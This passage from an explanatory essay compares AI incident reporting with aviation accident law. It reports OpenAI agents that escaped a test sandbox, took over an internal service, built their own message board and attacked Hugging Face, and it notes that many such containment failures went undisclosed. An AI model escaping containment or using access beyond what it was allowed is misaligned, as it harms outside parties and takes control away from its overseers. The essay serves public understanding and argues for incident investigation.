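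The Pentagon has not published a plan to prevent another such strike, and there is no public sign that it suspended Maven. The MAX also stayed in use while people argued about the cause of the Lion Air crash, but the FAA had declared it unsafe within nine days of the crash. Nobody has established that Maven was unsafe, so its continued use is not yet evidence of the same mistake.

### What the law required

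California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test. The law's provision on models that deceive their developers makes this arguable, but it is doubtful at best that OpenAI had to report a break-in that injured nobody.

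New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

New York's shorter deadline could matter. If both laws had covered OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, a report would have been due in New York by 8 July, the day the agents built their new message board, and in California by 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the tests had read it at once.

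The rules that applied to Lion Air went further by covering serious incidents in which nobody was hurt. Annex 13 also required an official investigation of the crash, and Boeing could not choose what the investigators asked. The two state laws require developers to report, but neither creates an accident investigator like KNKT, so outside scrutiny of the Hugging Face break-in depended first on OpenAI's invitation and later on California's consumer-protection and nuisance laws.

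SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the Minab strike, because it excludes lawful activity by the federal government from the catastrophic risks it covers. Annex 13 would not help much either, because it applies to civil aviation. The secrecy around Minab therefore has at least as much to do with military control of the investigation as with AI.

### Incidents that stayed out of the news

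The break-in and the strike became prominent partly because they harmed outsiders, who could speak publicly about them. Companies can more easily keep quiet about failures they catch internally. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. KQED could name only two leading developers that had disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic, though others may also have had them.

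Two prominent cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows that a developer can mistake a partial repair for an adequate one even when there is no pilot or operator to blame. Its later disclosure shows that a developer does not always point to outside causes. The cases also differ in too many ways to show why OpenAI published its findings and the Pentagon did not. OpenAI's victim had its own records and nobody disputed the cause, while the Pentagon was fighting a war and investigating itself.

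The 80 incidents would be a better sample. For each one, an investigator could ask whether OpenAI stopped the test, what it changed before restarting, and whether the behaviour returned. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. If the logs included failures that staff caught before harm occurred, researchers could also learn how often a first repair was enough.
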